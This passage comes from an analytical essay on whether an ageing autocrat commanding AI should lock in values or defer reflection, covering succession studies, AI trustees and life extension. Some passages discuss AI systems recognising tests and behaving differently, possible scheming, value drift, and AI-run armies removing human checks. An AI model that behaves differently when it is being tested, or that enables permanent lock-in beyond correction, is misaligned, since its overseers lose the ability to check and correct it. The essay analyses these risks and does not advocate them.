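Stalin and Mao are well-known examples because so much changed after them, so they may not be typical. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested the effect of losing a leader on a much larger set. Economic conditions affect when leaders lose power, which makes it hard to tell whether a new leader changed the economy or the economy caused the change of leader. Jones and Olken therefore looked only at leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy.

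"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) identifies 77 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, and 57 of these cases were usable. For each one, it compares average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, and tests whether the change was larger than that country's ordinary fluctuations would produce. Across all leaders, the changes varied about 31% more than chance would predict. The excess was 62% among autocrats, and there was none among leaders of democracies. The effect disappeared when the same test was run on dates five or six years before the deaths, which suggests that the deaths were responsible.

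*Do Leaders Matter?* estimates that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth, which over twenty years would make a country about 50% richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth could rise or fall after a leader died. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, but the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. The paper's method shows that leaders matter in general but doesn't measure how much any one leader contributed, which *Leader Value Added* tries to estimate.

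The zero average matters for s because the argument from mortality depends on the successor being worse. On growth, which nearly every ruler wants, successors did as well on average as the leaders they replaced, so a ruler who expects a less competent successor is probably overrating themselves. The fear is more justified when the ruler's aims are unusual, because an equally able and well-meaning successor will want something else.

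Jones and Olken also found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. They had less data on these, so they may have missed some effects. Even so, much of what a government does seems to continue after its ruler dies.

### Does succession change ideology?

The economist Bryan Caplan gives succession a much larger role. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes his argument that totalitarian regimes have ended either in military defeat or through succession, when a dictator died or stepped down and new leaders made the system less totalitarian. In a 2005 summary of his chapter for Econlib, Caplan pointed to the fall in killing after Stalin and the return of fairly normal life after Mao. If he is right, a ruler with a totalitarian creed should expect a low s.

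The three studies support him only in part. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding on repression fits his claim, though a return to normal could explain it. Jones and Olken's results fit it less well. They found strong effects on growth in the nine autocracies without political parties and none in the fifteen with them, and the Soviet Union and China were both party states. But the Soviet Union isn't in their sample, fifteen cases are too few to rule out an effect, and growth is a poor measure of ideology.

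The deaths of Mao and Deng both gave China's leaders an opportunity to change course. They did so after Mao's death, but they carried on with Deng's economic policies after he died in 1997. By then Deng had handed over the running of the country and his successors had done well out of his reforms, while many of the people who outlived Mao had suffered under his policies.

A change of leader does not always soften a regime. After party leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, Leonid Brezhnev reversed much of his liberalisation. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan grants that luck plays a part, calling China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of another Maoist fanatic. The historian Joseph Torigian attributes the struggles after Stalin and Mao to prestige, manipulation and coercion, in the words of his book's title. Democracy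 Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) discusses the book. If those factors decide who wins, the winner's beliefs are partly a matter of chance.

Caplan gives a better reason to expect moderation. He argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so prospects are poor until the founding generation has died. Later leaders rise by other routes and are likely to be less extreme. This is regression to the mean, and it gives the ruler a way to guess at s. The further a creed lies from what most people in the ruling group believe, the more of it a successor will probably drop. But a ruler with an unusual creed also has more reason to doubt it, and so often has more to gain from reflecting before making it permanent.

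### Rule by committee

Jones and Olken's result for autocracies with parties has two possible explanations. Parties may restrain whoever leads them, or they may choose successors who resemble the last leader. Either would help a ruler who hopes to leave a programme behind. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures are consistent with this, since 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or a similar institution.

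A ruling committee can also outlast a single ruler, because its members die one at a time. Suppose seven men of 72 share a creed and decide by majority vote. By the life table, each has a 66% chance of living another ten years, but the chance that at least four of them do is 81%. Over twenty years the advantage reverses, because each man has a 19% chance of surviving and the chance that at least four do is about 3%. Like-minded founders of the same age would therefore probably keep a decision in place longer than one person would, but not for the decades that the advisers' reflection would take.

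A committee can recruit successors much more safely than a dictator can. While the founders have a majority, they can watch a new member at work for years and remove one who turns out badly, without any of them risking a coup from a single heir. Some drift will happen anyway. If each newcomer keeps 90% of the outlook of the person they replace, 73% is left after every seat has changed hands three times. That loss matters for a committee meant to preserve a creed, but much less for one that only has to continue a process of reflection.

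One member often takes over a ruling committee. Stalin rose to sole power out of the collective leadership that followed Lenin. When Stalin died, his colleagues again agreed to rule together, but within four months they had arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. They pushed Georgy Malenkov out of the premiership in 1955, and by 1958 Khrushchev led both the party and the government. A committee that commanded AI systems could guard against this by having them obey only orders approved by a majority, which no Politburo could demand of its army. But the members would have to set up that rule before any of them was strong enough to refuse it.

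### A range for the successor value

The collapse rates allow a rough estimate of s if we assume that a collapsed regime is worth nothing to the dead ruler, and that half of what he cares about survives in a personal dictatorship that lasts and 70% in a lasting regime with a strong party. Both shares are guesses, though the cases above make them plausible. A personal ruler would then have an s of about 0.39 and a party leader about 0.66. With g still at 0.5 and no added risk of a coup, the 72-year-old man could wait a little over 12 years as a personal ruler and about 15 as a party leader, compared with 10.9 in the base case.

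Both estimates may be too high for a ruler whose power rests on AI. Past regimes survived because generals and officials stood to lose if the regime fell, so they united behind a new leader. If AI systems run the army and the police, the ruler doesn't need such people, and nobody has a strong reason to preserve the regime. Control would pass to whoever the AI systems obey next, who might be a carefully chosen successor or the first person to gain access to the controls.

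In past regimes, later successors could correct earlier ones. The Soviet Union passed from Stalin to Khrushchev, then Brezhnev, and eventually Gorbachev, and each later leader could undo some of what the previous one had done. A ruler who dies holding the means of lock-in can't count on a third or fourth successor to put things right, because the first might lock in values that later ones can't change.

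## Could AI finish the reflection sooner, or carry out a dead ruler's wishes?

A bad successor can do harm only if the ruler dies before the reflection ends and the successor is then free to choose. AI systems that think much faster than people might finish the reflection while the ruler is still alive. Alternatively, an AI trustee, a system charged with carrying out the ruler's instructions after the ruler's death, might leave the successor with nothing to decide.

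### How much of the reflection can AI speed up?

The 72-year-old man in the base case can wait up to 10.9 years. If the reflection would take people 20 years, AI has to make it nearly twice as fast. Transistors send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons do, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, but some of the work may have to happen at human speed, which would limit the total speedup (Amdahl's law). If half of the 20 years can't be shortened, even infinitely fast AI leaves ten, just within his limit. If 60% can't, it leaves twelve, and he should still lock in his views today. A man who hates his successor has a limit of 6.5 years, so for him just under a third of the work at most can stay at human speed.

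AI could probably shorten the theoretical work a great deal by listing the possible moral views, finding where each contradicts itself and working out what each implies for cases nobody has considered. But the ruler would still have to be convinced. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that keep reasoning about ethics. He expects that people would often not believe such systems when they reached unwelcome conclusions, just as people seldom defer to experts on non-factual questions. A ruler who receives a complete moral theory after a week must either take it on trust or spend years learning enough to judge it.

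Experience takes time too. The ruler has firm views on how families should live, and a trial of another way of raising children needs about twenty years to produce its first adults. AI could run the trial on simulated people instead, but present simulations are a poor substitute. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans and put the simulations through five published psychology experiments that the real people had also taken. The simulations overstated the effects of the experimental treatments by a median factor of 4.9, even when they drew on two-hour interviews and surveys. A ruler who relied on them would mistake small effects for large ones.

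Public argument may be the slowest part of reflection. A vote takes months to organise, but people need longer to hear the arguments, raise objections and change their minds, and some moral change comes only as younger people replace older ones. A ruler who doesn't care about consent can skip all this. An ageing ruler therefore has a reason to consult fewer people as well as to finish early.

The ruler can benefit from the fast parts of reflection before the slow parts finish. In the yearly version of the model, getting 90% of the gain within one year instead of 20 raises the expected value of the future from 1.07 to about 1.42. But faster thinking also speeds up the rest of the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect wars and shifts of power to come faster too, so a single year could bring a lot of turmoil. An extra 2% yearly risk of losing power or judgement would shorten the 72-year-old's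 wait by more than two and a half years, and AI would have to save him at least that much time to make up for it.

### How an order could outlast the person who gave it

Writing preserves only a little of what a dead person wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing values in minds instead. A whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a person's brain, could answer questions about any new case. (If the copy went on ruling, the ruler would in effect have survived, which is a different proposal.) Without an emulation, an AI system could spend years learning what the ruler means by, say, religious freedom, and ask about difficult cases while the ruler can still answer.

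Stored minds can pick up errors like any other data, so the next step is to keep many copies and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of picking up a given error between checks, most of three copies will have it about 3 times in 10,000, and most of nine copies about once in 80 million. This assumes that errors affect the copies independently. A fire could damage every copy in the same building, so the copies must be kept in different parts of the world. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

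An AI trustee has to learn how the world has changed since the ruler gave the order, and learning can change the AI even if the original is stored perfectly. The proposed remedy is to start an untouched copy of the original for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. Because the presentation of the facts could affect the answer, several copies receive them in different orders and then compare conclusions. To counter effectively random drift, many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the question independently, and the majority decides. Voting can't remove a flaw that all the copies share, such as a misunderstanding the ruler never noticed.

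Reset copies can also detect drift. The institution gives an earlier copy a short, faithful summary of what a later copy now wants. If the earlier copy is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken, the later copy has probably drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that such methods also block changes that come from learning. An AI copy with a typical slave owner's values would have reported the abolition of slavery as drift. A trustee enforcing a fixed creed could therefore use the test as it stands, but one continuing the reflection couldn't.

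A ruler can build up stability in stages, so the trustee doesn't need to be perfect from the start. A trustee that guards a 20-year reflection has to last 20 years before it acts, which is far easier than lasting a million.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storage and about defending an institution that already dominates the world are solid. They are less sure that people can give AI systems the intended goals and that the systems will keep them, and they can't rule out every source of drift. But the ruler's problem is easier than the general problem of making AI safe. The trustee needs only human-level ability, and its values need only be close to the ruler's. It can also be slow and expensive, since no other system competes with it.

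### Deferring with an instruction in place

Suppose the ruler gives a contingent instruction, an order that takes effect only if they die before the reflection ends. It tells the trustee to enact the ruler's present views. If the trustee reliably obeys, dying early produces the same future as locking in today, so s is 1. Deferring is then worth

p(1 + g) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + pg.

Locking in today is worth 1. As long as g isn't negative and waiting has no other downside, deferring is at least as good as locking in early, and better whenever the ruler has some chance of living to learn something. This holds however old the ruler is and however much they dislike the heir. For the 72-year-old man with a 20-year reflection and a 19% chance of surviving it, the instruction raises the value of deferring from 0.45 to about 1.10.

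He can do better by revising the instruction. If the gain comes gradually and he rewrites it every birthday, he leaves behind the best view he has reached, and deferring is worth about 1.35. If a trustee told to continue the reflection reached the conclusions he would have reached himself, the future would be worth 1.5 whether he lived or died, and his death rate would no longer affect the choice. In either case the argument from mortality fails, because the ruler can bind the future without acting now.

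A real trustee might fail. If failure leaves the choice to a successor whose future is worth 0.2, the 72-year-old man's limit depends on how likely the trustee is to enact his present views:

| Chance that the trustee succeeds | Resulting value of s | Longest wait at 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 10.9 years |
| 50% | 0.6 | 14.5 years |
| 75% | 0.8 | 17.8 years |
| 90% | 0.92 | about 21 years |
| 100% | 1 | no limit |

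For a 20-year reflection, the trustee has to be about 85% reliable, or 94% if the successor's future is worth −1. A trustee that finishes the reflection as well as the ruler would have needs to be only 53% reliable, or 65% if it achieves half the gain. This lower threshold matters because a trustee may well be less reliable at continuing a reflection than at enforcing a written creed, which is easier to specify and check.

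These thresholds are probably too strict, because they assume that early lock-in works perfectly. Like a contingent instruction, a lock-in is an order that AI systems must keep obeying after the ruler's death. If each order fails 30% of the time, locking in today is worth 0.76, and waiting 20 years with a contingent instruction is worth 0.83. A ruler who doubts AI systems in general should expect less from both plans. Only a risk that affects the contingent instruction and not the lock-in gives the ruler a reason to act now.

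### Do unchanging institutions last?

One sceptic doubts that groups will ever be "immortal", in the sense of keeping the same aims and much the same power over very long periods. He thinks some forms of lock-in are likely, but not the more radical ones. He also worries that a civilisation aiming for such permanence would restrict innovation and slowly decay.

The best reply comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who ask why governments have fallen in the past and whether the same causes would still operate. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. New technology has often favoured new values, as farming probably favoured hierarchy, but it is unlikely to let a weak faction overtake one that already controls almost everything. Soldiers and officials have betrayed their rulers, but a state run by loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on them,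 and those systems needn't age. Nearly all of this assumes total dominance, loyal AI or both, so it shows only that the collapse of past regimes is weak evidence about one run by AI, not that a permanent institution would work. The reply deals less well with institutional rot, because AI copies reset to their original state could still apply rules that no longer suit the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology could quite easily avoid changes in its values, which is close to conceding the sceptic's point about innovation.

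If the sceptic is right, the ruler has less reason to hurry. A creed that decays after three hundred years is worth much less than a permanent one, and a successor's creed would decay too. The contingent instruction would still have to last through the twenty years of reflection, but ordinary institutions last much longer than that.

### How a contingent instruction could fail when a lock-in would not

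A ruler who locks in a creed today can watch the AI systems enforce it and correct their mistakes. If the ruler instead leaves instructions that take effect only after death, any problems will appear when the ruler can no longer fix them. The ruler can test the instructions in simulations, but a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently.

No developer has yet kept an AI system under a single standing order for twenty years, and what researchers report about current systems is not reassuring. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AI to take over most important decisions, says that today's systems lack consistent and stable preferences and that people should hand over power only once this changes. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposed AI tool that would predict what treatment an unconscious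 patient would have chosen. They accept that the wording of a question can sway a language model's answer, and expect better methods to reduce the problem. An heir who can't alter the ruler's AI trustee might therefore still influence it by choosing how to describe the situation. Giving several copies the facts in different orders would help, provided the heir doesn't write all the descriptions.

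Another risk is that an AI trustee upgraded to a new model every few years might interpret the same instruction differently after each upgrade. Park and colleagues found that their simulations of the same people had different distortions when they used an older model, GPT-4o, instead of Claude Opus 5.5. If the trustee never changed models, it would fall behind other AI systems unless the ruler also held those back.

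The ruler could avoid some of these problems by putting the present creed into force now and keeping the sole right to change it, a right that would lapse at death. The AI systems would enforce the creed from the first day, so the ruler could correct them, and nothing would have to switch on at a critical moment. But the ruler would be reflecting in a society that already lived by the creed, where few people would argue against it, and this would probably reduce g. The ruler would also have to postpone irreversible steps, such as sending out settlers who could never be recalled.

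### Incapacity without death

Dementia is harder to verify than death, and an instruction that mentions only death doesn't cover it. Suppose the 72-year-old runs a 2% yearly risk of losing his judgement, and that the successor then takes over. If the trustee acts only on his death, a 20-year reflection is worth about 0.89, so he should lock in his views today. If the trustee also acts on incapacity, the same reflection is worth about 1.06, so he should defer.

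Advance directives, which state what treatments people would want if they could no longer decide, show how hard that clause is to write. Most people never make one. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the medical debate, reports that even existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. A ruler has more at stake than a patient, and more time to work through the cases with a trustee that can ask about each one.

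The harder problem is deciding when the clause applies. Suppose that after ten years of reflection, an 82-year-old ruler announces that the creed was wrong and cancels the instruction. The reflection may have worked as intended, or the change may be an early sign of illness. A trustee that is too quick to assume illness will enforce the old creed against a ruler who has learned something, while one that never suspects it will obey a confused man or whoever is influencing him. While still well, the ruler can write tests into the order, such as requiring himself to confirm any major change after a year and explain it to advisers he picked in advance. These tests would delay a healthy ruler only a little.

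On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed a similar question for humanity as a whole: whether people should be able to take back decisions they had handed to AI or should "tie ourselves to the mast". The ruler has reason to do both at different times. They should be able to cancel anything while they are well, but once they no longer are, the decisions they made earlier should stand.

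### Heirs who tamper

An heir who dislikes the instruction can try to undermine it for as long as the reflection lasts. Storing copies around the world protects them against accidents, but an heir who runs the data centres may be able to reach them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is highly centralised. An early lock-in faces the same attackers, but the ruler is alive to fight the first of them. The ruler could also keep heirs away from the systems, but then no one could correct an error after the ruler's death.

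The wording of the instruction affects who wants the ruler dead. If the trustee is to enact the ruler's present views, people who share those views and fear where the reflection is heading would gain from an early death. Courtiers who rose under the old creed, for example, might see the ruler's doubts as a reason to act quickly. This resembles the crown-prince problem, except that the danger comes from the ruler's most faithful followers. If the trustee is to continue the reflection instead, these followers gain nothing by killing the ruler, since the questions stay open. The ruler could also order the trustee to enact the old creed unless the death is suspicious, and to finish the reflection if it is, which would remove the motive for murder.

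### Would the trustee know what the ruler wanted?

A loyal trustee could still misread the ruler's wishes. Tests of how well language models imitate particular people have produced widely differing results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of that person. They ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. On a measure where random guessing scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748, barely above the 0.746 scored by simulations given only facts such as age, education and party.

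Park and colleagues had better results with a newer model. On questions from a standard American survey about politics, religion and family, simulations given interview and survey data matched the person's answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for simulations given only demographic facts. The people themselves gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. But the interviews covered topics close to those in the survey questions. They gave a basis for inferring about four answers in ten and contained another one in ten outright. The extra data did not improve predictions of how people played games for real money.

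A trustee would face questions that nobody thought to ask the ruler, so the weaker results are probably the better guide. A lifetime of recordings might also help less than hoped, since Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview and accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Rulers are also unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), older models, including GPT-4, read Facebook users' posts and filled in personality questionnaires on their behalf. The models did best on people near the middle of each scale and often placed people at the extremes too close to the average. A trustee with the same tendency would make a ruler's strange creed more ordinary.

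Human heirs may be no better than AI at judging what a dead ruler would have wanted. Earp and colleagues report that an early prototype predicted patients' medical choices with up to 70.6% accuracy, at least as good as typical estimates for the relatives who now decide for them. Those relatives usually want to follow the patient's wishes, but a ruler's heirs may prefer to misread what the ruler wanted.

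In the two-week retest, people changed about one answer in five, so an instruction to follow "my present views" is less definite than it sounds, and better technology won't solve that problem. Core convictions are probably steadier than survey answers. Still, a ruler would do well to write the instruction several times, some months apart, and make permanent only what appears in every version.

Even if the trustee sometimes misreads him, the 72-year-old with a 20-year reflection should still defer if the trustee preserves at least 88% of the value of his present views. Early lock-in also needs an interpreter, because any creed meant to last will have to be applied to cases its founder never imagined. A ruler who locks in today can settle the first few years of these cases in person, but the trustee must settle the rest, so over a million years the advantage is tiny. A ruler who defers can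 spend the same years having the trustee predict their decisions and correcting it when it is wrong, which no one can do for an unconscious patient.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should use such predictions at all. Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) criticises the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which Earp and colleagues defend. Marchegiani argues that if a patient's own words settle the question, the family should read them, with their date and context. If they don't, she argues, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, and the family often can't tell. She proposes a tool that finds the relevant statements and quotes them. Earp and colleagues reply to such critics that nobody can know for certain what an unconscious patient would have wanted, so the sensible course is to compare the available methods and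 use the best.

Marchegiani's division works well for a ruler's trustee. The trustee can follow the ruler's clear statements, and where there are none, it can leave the question open and continue the reflection instead of guessing what the ruler would have said. A patient's family can't do this because treatment decisions must be made soon, but most decisions about the far future can be made later.

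### A trustee that keeps thinking

The choice then depends on how well AI can reflect. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that AI systems are more likely than people to find the correct moral theory, if there is one, and that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one shaped by the correct theory. If a ruler's present views were as good as the compromise, g would be at least 9, and a trustee with one chance in twelve of succeeding would beat a certain lock-in. These numbers are guesses, and a ruler who judged the outcome by present standards would accept few of them. But even a much smaller gain would favour a trustee that reasons well.

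He wants several things in place before a handover, including strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, a record of good decisions on smaller matters and a willingness to change their values for good reasons. The ruler can check the trustee's decisions by letting it run a company or a province first. Philosophical skill is harder to check. The podcast discussed training AI systems with different standards of reasoning and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions, but Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could judge their own philosophy well enough for such schemes. Systems trained on much the same text might agree because of that text. Developers might also train away any conclusion that struck them as weird, leaving a trustee that can only confirm what people already believe. The ruler could test for this by giving the trustee the moral beliefs and arguments of 1800 and seeing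 whether it comes to reject slavery, though a system that already knows how history went may pass without reflecting.

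## How far could life extension remove the deadline?

A ruler who doubts that any AI trustee would finish the reflection faithfully can still keep the choice open by living long enough to finish it in person. Medicine could provide the extra years by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing, and these would change the ruler's decision by very different amounts.

### Slowing, stopping and reversing

In the base case, a man of 72 can wait 10.9 years before his chance of surviving drops below the 62% he needs. A treatment that halved the speed at which he ages from today would slow the rise in his death rate and extend this limit to about 14 years. A treatment that stopped ageing altogether would hold his chance of dying at 2.7% a year. He would then live another 37 years on average, but his limit would be only about 18 years. His chance of living through the advisers' 20-year reflection would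 be 58%, still below the 62% he needs, so he should still lock in his views today.

Reversal has a much larger effect, because it removes the risk that a 72-year-old body already carries.

| Treatment given today to a man of 72 | Longest wait in the base case |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 years |
| Ageing at half speed | about 14 years |
| Ageing stops | about 18 years |
| He becomes 40 again, then ages normally | about 37 years |
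| He gets a healthy 20-year-old's death rate and keeps it | about 680 years |

The last row uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which Bostrom takes as a conservative guess at what superintelligence could do for medicine. In developed countries, healthy people in their early twenties have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. A person who kept that rate permanently would live about 1,400 years on average. The constant-rate formula multiplies life expectancy by 0.486, which gives a limit of 680 years, compared with 6.3 years for a ruler with 13 years left. The ends of Bostrom's range, 0.08% and 0.05%, give limits of about 610 and 970 years.

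Any of these would cover a reflection lasting decades or a few centuries, but not the ten thousand years of debate that MacAskill once imagined. A person who kept a 20-year-old's death rate would have less than a one in a thousand chance of living that long.

### What medicine can do so far

Several drugs that doctors already prescribe might slow ageing, including metformin, a diabetes drug, and rapamycin, an immunosuppressant. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved them for particular conditions but not for longevity (Pattillo, 2025, *Could organ transplants really help you live to 150?*). Even if they do slow ageing, they belong in the second row of the table.

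The best-known attempt at reversal is cellular reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes could turn a mature cell back into something like an embryonic cell, which can become any type of cell. Researchers into ageing want to reprogram cells only partly, so that they become younger but remain the same type. A cell reprogrammed too far loses its normal function and may become cancerous.

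The first test in people began in 2026, when a patient received ER-100, a gene therapy from the American company Life Biosciences. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* describes how a disabled virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. The researchers left out the fourth because of its link to cancer. Patients take the antibiotic doxycycline to switch the genes on. The researchers chose the eye because any harm should stay there, and they plan to treat about 18 people.

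In October, Life Biosciences (2026) announced results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. After 56 days, none had suffered a serious side effect. Two did better on a standard visual field test, with clear improvement at 28% or more of the points tested. An independent safety board recommended tripling the dose.

These results are a promising start for an eye treatment but weak evidence about lifespan. The patients knew they were getting the therapy, scores on such tests vary from one sitting to the next, and the figures come from the company's own press release. Treating an eye also avoids the hardest part of extending a ruler's life, which is reaching every organ without causing cancer in any of them.

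AI has so far helped mainly with finding and designing molecules. In 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised language model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In a dish, cells given the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain reprogramming markers as cells given the originals. The same year, Insilico Medicine published a 71-patient trial of a drug for lung scarring. AI had picked the drug's biological target and designed the molecule. Patients on the largest once-daily dose gained lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. Neither study tested whether people live longer, and testing that takes years, however quickly AI designs a treatment.

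### Forecasts on both sides

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, and he thinks this faster progress could double it again, to about 150. He accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so a very effective treatment would get through them faster.

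The demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues argued against this in *Nature Aging* the same year. They examined deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the places where people live longest, and in the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They concluded that, unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 this century.

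The two forecasts are compatible, because Olshansky's has an exception for what Amodei predicts. Olshansky and Amodei disagree about how well the record of medicine without powerful AI predicts medicine with it. A ruler who controls such AI has more reason than most people to agree with Amodei, but a trend in biology that has held for thirty years deserves weight until a treatment breaks it.

Specialists in ageing are also divided. Pattillo asked two of them whether people might reach 150 this century. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for research on ageing in California, called it "more like a pipe dream" and hopes to help everyone reach 95 or 100. He is sure that drugs with a lasting effect on ageing will exist within 20 years. Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine thought the chances of reaching 150 were high and expected anyone who got there to have a young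 body.

### Rulers who want to live longer

Pattillo was asking about 150 because Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, had just been overheard discussing it. A microphone picked up their conversation on 3 September 2025 as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Xi said that people once rarely lived to 70, but that now "at 70 years, you are still a child". Putin replied that doctors would be able to transplant organs repeatedly, so that people could grow younger and even become immortal. Xi said that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century. Kim Jong Un was with them, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025).

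Meduza's *From hot mics to hard math* traces the number 150 to a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications* by the physicist Peter Fedichev and colleagues. They used blood tests and fitness-tracker data to study how quickly people's bodies recover from stress. Recovery slows with age, and they estimated that it would fail completely somewhere between the ages of 120 and 150. This range was their estimate of the maximum human lifespan, and the paper offered no way of reaching 150.

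Transplants are also unlikely to remove the deadline. Heart disease, strokes and other disorders of the circulation cause 35% of deaths after 65 in developed countries, and cancer causes another 21%. Surgeons can replace a heart but not a brain or every diseased blood vessel, and new organs don't cure cancer. Transplant patients also have to take drugs that suppress the immune system, which raise the risk of infections and cancer.

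Russia's state programme New Health Preservation Technologies pursues some of these ideas. Scientists working on it hope to print replacement organs, or grow them in miniature pigs, by 2030. They say they have already printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that the Kurchatov Institute, run by Putin's friend Mikhail Kovalchuk, has helped set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. The institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys. According to Yair Navot (2026) of the Israeli news site ynet, Putin's elder daughter, the endocrinologist Maria Vorontsova, has proposed that people first aim to reach 85 or 90, then break through the limits of biology.

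Press reports often put the programme's cost at $26 billion, a figure from the *Wall Street Journal* that The News' *Inside Putin's $26bn quest for longevity* (2026) repeats. A Russian report, GxP News' *Ministry of Health* (2025), puts the planned budget up to 2030 at about 60 billion roubles of federal money and 150 billion from other sources. At the exchange rate used in TASS's *Russia to allocate $61.4 bln for new national projects in 2025*, this is about $2.3 billion, less than a tenth of the figure in the press. The reason for the gap isn't clear.

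Actual spending is smaller still. The government spent 4.84 billion roubles (about $52 million) on the programme in 2025, according to the pharmaceutical company PharmEco (2026), and only one of the programme's five parts mentions longevity. *Russia's Federal budget provides 1.5 bln rouble boost for genetic research centres* (GxP News, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the government had spent 9.8% of the programme's allocation for that year, compared with 19.8% across all of Russia's national projects. The official targets are also modest, with life expectancy to reach 78 by 2030 and 81 by 2036.

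The science behind it is hard to judge because the researchers have published little in major international journals. La Nación's *El multimillonario plan de Putin para retrasar el envejecimiento* reports that Alexander Ostrovskiy, an organ-printing pioneer who left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argues that without publications there are no real results. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza in 2024 that the project came from "an obsession amplified by lobbying".

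That remark points to a risk for any ageing ruler. People who want money for longevity research, or who want to please the ruler, will say that treatment is close. A ruler who believes them will wait longer than the odds justify and may die before deciding whether to lock in values. Whether that is bad for anyone else depends on the successor.

### Why the arrival date matters

A treatment that doesn't exist yet can change what the ruler should do today. Suppose the reflection will take 100 years and the ruler is 72, with 13 years left on average. Nobody of 72 lives another 100 years without life extension, so without it the ruler should lock in today. Now suppose that in five years a treatment will give the ruler a 20-year-old's death rate. With a constant death rate until then, the ruler has a 0.68 chance of surviving the five years and a 0.93 chance of surviving the other 95. The chance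 of surviving all 100 years is therefore 0.64, slightly above the 0.615 needed, so the ruler should defer. If the treatment takes ten years to arrive, the chance of surviving all 100 years falls to 0.43, and the ruler should lock in.

If we use the life table instead of the constant rate, a man of 72 has about an 80% chance of finishing the reflection if treatment arrives in five years, and a 61.6% chance if it arrives in ten. The second figure is almost exactly the chance he needs, so his deadline for the treatment is about ten years, compared with 5.4 years at the constant rate.

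Forecasts of when treatment will arrive fall on both sides of that date. If Amodei's 5 to 10 years began today and ended in full rejuvenation, the 72-year-old would not have to cut his reflection short. Verdin's 20 years would be too late for most men that age, since only 19% live that long, and Verdin was talking only about slowing ageing. Relying on either forecast would be less risky for a ruler of 60 than for a ruler of 80.

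Real forecasts are also uncertain. Suppose the ruler thinks the treatment will either arrive in five years or come too late to help. If he had to make a final choice today, he would need to be about 77% sure it will arrive in time to justify deferring. But he can also wait five years and lock in his present views if it hasn't arrived, so he needs to be only about 34% sure, even if he learns nothing from reflecting in the meantime. The drawback of waiting is a 15% chance that he dies before he finds out.

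The ruler can also speed up life extension. If he commands most of the world's AI, he can direct it to work on ageing first, and volunteers could test treatments while he waits. He might also take a treatment that isn't fully tested. For the same 100-year reflection, a 72-year-old offered rejuvenation today could accept up to a 34% chance that it would kill him at once and still do better by deferring than by locking in his values now. Few patients would accept that risk, and a ruler who values the reflection this highly would still have to overcome the same fear of dying.

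A ruler could gain time more easily by leaving a contingent instruction, since even a moderately reliable AI trustee would let them wait longer for the treatment.

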